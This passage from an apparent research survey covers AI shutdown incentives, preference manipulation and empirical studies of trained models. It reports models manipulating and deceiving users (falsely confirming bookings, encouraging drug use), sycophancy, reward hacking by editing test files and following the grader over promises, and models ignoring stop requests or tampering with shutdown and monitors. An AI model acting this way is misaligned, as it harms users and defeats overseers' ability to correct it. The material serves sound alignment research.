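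For example, let the task be worth between −10 and 10, and let the weights be 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting instead of acting improves the first term by 2 × 73 = 146. Nayebi's condition on the top weight compares this with the most the assistant could gain through truthfulness (84), low impact (41) and the task (20), a total of 145. Nayebi proves that when all the weights are suitable, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, says only true things, has as little impact as possible, and pursues the task within those limits. A further theorem, which covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

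The weighted sum is still a single number, so the protection comes from what that number rewards. The top objective rewards obedience directly, which works because the game has only three moves and the designers can label each one. In a richer setting, they would have to recognise every action that amounts to bypassing a person. An assistant that always waits for approval also leaves every decision to people, which Carey wanted to avoid when considering ties between obeying and carrying on. The truthfulness objective checks whether each statement is true, so the assistant can still mislead with true statements.

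Nayebi separately proves that a corrigible assistant can still make people worse off on average. To rule this out for the ranked design, Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's conditions of harmless shutdown and vigilance. Vigilance is again an assumption about people that the assistant may be able to undermine. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk shifts to how well the separate objectives are learned and evaluated.

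### Is it a fault to cause one's own shutdown?

All three designs discourage an agent from bringing about its own shutdown. Nayebi's assistant loses a point for switching itself off. Hudson's agent gains nothing by triggering a request, and Thornley's won't give up anything to make shutdown come earlier or later. Thornley justifies this in the earlier paper by arguing that an agent that tries to cause a press challenges human control of the button as much as one that tries to prevent it.

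Thorstad (June 2026) exempts agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe from the requirement not to encourage shutdown, because encouraging it may not be a fault in that case. These agents must still shut down when asked, must not try to prevent shutdown requests, and must otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Thorstad and Thornley address different questions. Thorstad asks whether people could stop a malfunctioning agent before a catastrophe, and an agent that asks them to stop it would not prevent them from doing so. Thornley wants an agent that is useful and leaves the button to people, so an agent that keeps getting itself shut down fails both requirements.

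The dispute narrows further once we distinguish revealing a danger from creating one. A delivery robot that reports its failing brakes may cause someone to press the shutdown button, and nobody would want it to hide the problem. But a robot that values being off could cut its own brakes to get the button pressed and still meet all three of Thorstad's remaining requirements.

A better requirement would let an agent cause a press by giving people accurate information but not let it gain from the press itself. Hudson's transformation prevents the agent from gaining from the press, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives. But it doesn't itself give the agent a reason to provide accurate information. If reporting a problem with the brakes takes a minute and the original goal counts only parcels, the transformed robot stays silent to save the minute.

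## Changing human preferences and evidence from trained models

An uninfluenceable learning process only uncovers facts, so it needs a fact about what people want that doesn't depend on what the agent does. If a person's preferences depend on the agent's behavior, the environment contains a different set of preferences for each way the agent might act, and the designers have to specify which set counts.

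*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The assistant can know about both requests and still not know which to follow. If its designers tell it to satisfy Alice's later preferences, it has a reason to soothe her worries about her health, because she will then be easier to please.

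Alice may have a single true reward function behind her changing answers. The paper considers two ways to find it. Designers could infer it from her answers, but they would need an accurate model of how moods, mistakes and temptations distort what she says, and nobody can in general learn a person's biases and goals together. Or they could ask Alice when she is fully informed, calm and impartial, but no real person ever is. These objections don't prove that there is no such function, but designers can't build a process that learns it if they have no way to find it.

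### Two versions of Bob

The paper extends the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. It adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows:

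| | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives each step as it happens. If it leaves him alone for H steps, it earns 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it earns −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Converting him earns more from three steps onwards (100 against 30), and over ten steps it earns 800 against 100. Original Bob would score those ten steps at −1,000 and converted Bob would score them at 1,000, so no policy is best by both standards.

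Having original Bob give conversion a much lower score would not fix this objective, because converted Bob could raise his own score in reply, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding the scores also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

The paper compares eight objectives and uses a second example to distinguish them further. Derek longs to be a poet, but living as one would make him unhappy and turn him against that life. His assistant can encourage him or leave him alone. The table shows the best policy under each objective, assuming Bob starts as his original self and there are enough steps to make converting him worthwhile.

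| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the agent had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
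| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the agent may not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them: no version of the person may do worse than if the agent had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

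Real-time and final reward give the agent the most direct reason to change people, since making a person easier to please raises the score. Initial reward can lock in a person's original preferences, though it looks safer because later preferences don't count. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he starts to change his mind.

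The natural-shifts objective is close to the counterfactual agent, with "do nothing" as its default policy. Derek would keep his ambition if the assistant did nothing, so the assistant judges everything by that ambition and persuades him to live in a way that he then scores at −10 per step. Uninfluenceable learning therefore prevents the agent from changing the goal it serves, but it doesn't protect the person from being changed by the agent.

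The paper counts this as an incentive to influence Derek because its definition is broader than the one used with causal diagrams. An objective creates such an incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. The change can be a means to reward or a side effect. Even an objective that rewarded random behaviour would count, if that behaviour shifted people's preferences.

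Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harmful influence in both examples, but only by having the agent do nothing. ParetoUD allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, but no such influence exists when the versions disagree strongly, as Bob's do.

A third example is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired and at 100 when energised. Many people would approve of the nudge but not of converting Bob, yet no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. This seems the paper's most persuasive argument, because measuring preferences more accurately wouldn't answer it. The designers first have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

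They also cannot avoid the choice by making the agent plan less far ahead. Clickbait can be the best choice for a recommender that looks one step ahead, because users lose trust later. A longer horizon lets the agent account for that loss, but it also gives the agent time to make up the initial loss from converting someone like Bob. The paper proves a general result for permanent changes between two reward functions. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, making the change yields more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

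The paper compares recommenders that maximise engagement to systems with real-time reward, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers to systems with final reward, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Trained systems could respond to these incentives in two ways. Training can reinforce a habit, such as flattery, because flattering answers received higher ratings. Or a system can work out that an action will change its later reward and choose it for that reason. The theorems describe agents of the second kind. A habit can do just as much harm, but it gives less reason to expect the system to find methods that training never rewarded.

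Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a simulated thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle. About 128,000 starting prompts covered four kinds of conversation:

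- In *therapy talk*, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- In *booking assistance*, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In *action advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks.
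- In *political questions*, the model learned to agree with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers also trained models on therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The models learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

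The attempted repairs had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy talk. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter removed the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A penalty for manipulation has the same weakness, because it discourages only what fits its definition.

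The experiment shows that ratings can reinforce manipulation, but not that the model planned it. In therapy talk, each conversation had a single response, so there was no later rating to influence. The action-advice task comes closer to Bob's case, because users who took the harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training therefore favoured messages that raised later ratings, whether or not the model foresaw the effect.

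When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning usually justified harmful answers as good for the user and often supported deceiving users for their supposed benefit. They don't treat this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour was not much worse. The study used only simulated users, which were built to be easy to exploit.

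### Ratings from real users

Meta tested a milder version on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji, which people attach to about one in a thousand chatbot responses. The researchers trained a model on past conversations to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

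| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to end conversations too early. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This resembles managing the news, since a farewell raises the predicted score without improving the answer.

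Reinforced behaviour is enough to explain the result. During training, the chatbot's answers went to the predictor rather than to users, so it couldn't learn how to change a person's preferences over time. The result does show that the problem isn't confined to simulated users, though saying goodbye too often is far less serious than encouraging drug use.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable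 answers.

User approval also affected the decision to launch. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version. Misleading ratings would therefore have affected both the training reward and the evidence that training had worked. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

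OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and the company didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of user ratings. Training rewarded agreeable answers and the model gave more of them, but nothing in the account suggests that GPT-4o planned to change how users would rate it later.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could expose harm that users notice only later, as with clickbait. But a system trained on long-term satisfaction could also gain from influencing people more slowly, including by changing what satisfies them.

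### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A harder question is whether training can make a model pursue reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as an automatic check of its code. A model that has only learned habits that score well doesn't count as reward-seeking.

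When the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

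The researchers reversed both preferences because their first attempts, which described only one party's wishes, gave ambiguous results. A model that learned what the grader liked could reasonably infer that users liked it too. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions weren't just responding more strongly to everything they read.

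In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
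|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9%. Whether the model kept its promises depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a much larger gap late in training.

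Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to adapt its output to what it believes about the grader. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted one of this version's style choices by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair of models based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

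Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the rise was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

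Even so, this evidence is closer to the theorems than the studies of user ratings are, because the late version of o3 acted on what it believed about its reward. In this, it resembles the agent that must maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain. But the researchers gave o3 no way to change the grader's standard, so they didn't test whether it would try. Some versions searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but reading the script reveals the standard without changing it.

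The definition also doesn't specify the model's motive. One model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to avoid being retrained and losing some other goal. Only the second is using approval to control what it will pursue later, but both get the same score on the test.

### Stopping when asked

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on the shutdown button. Its method inserts a request to stop into a recording of an AI agent at work and tests what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its trusted operator. Continuing to work counts as non-compliance.

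The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three software datasets. They made six kinds of request, such as a direct order or a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget (its allowance of text), at ten positions in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The models did not comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' conversations, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

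They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and planted false stop requests in files and data that the agents read during their tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
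| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | **26 of 32** |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore come from doubt about who is asking. Some doubt is useful because a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, but a model that distrusts every request is hard to stop. Even with the check available, models called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, and few of those models had used the check.

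Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all the non-compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that it was. Some models' stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated one token-budget warning, which included an instruction to stop immediately, as a reason to fix the code quickly before the budget ran out.

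None of these results show a model planning to protect or change its future reward. A habit of finishing tasks, reinforced by training, would explain most of them. The tests also cover only the first of Soares and colleagues' five requirements, that the agent shuts down when asked. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. An agent given a balancing reward could also pass the tests but still press its own shutdown button or build machines that ignore the button.

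Tests that let a model interfere with the shutdown mechanism are closer to the situation the theorems describe. In Schlatter's experiments, some models tampered with it to finish their maths problems, and in Hudson's, prompting models with a transformed goal greatly reduced attempts to disable or evade a monitor. Such tampering prevents correction, and the theorems predict it for an agent that expects to do better uncorrected. But the models were working on tasks given in their prompts, so the results provide little evidence about goals a model might acquire in training and try to protect from correction.
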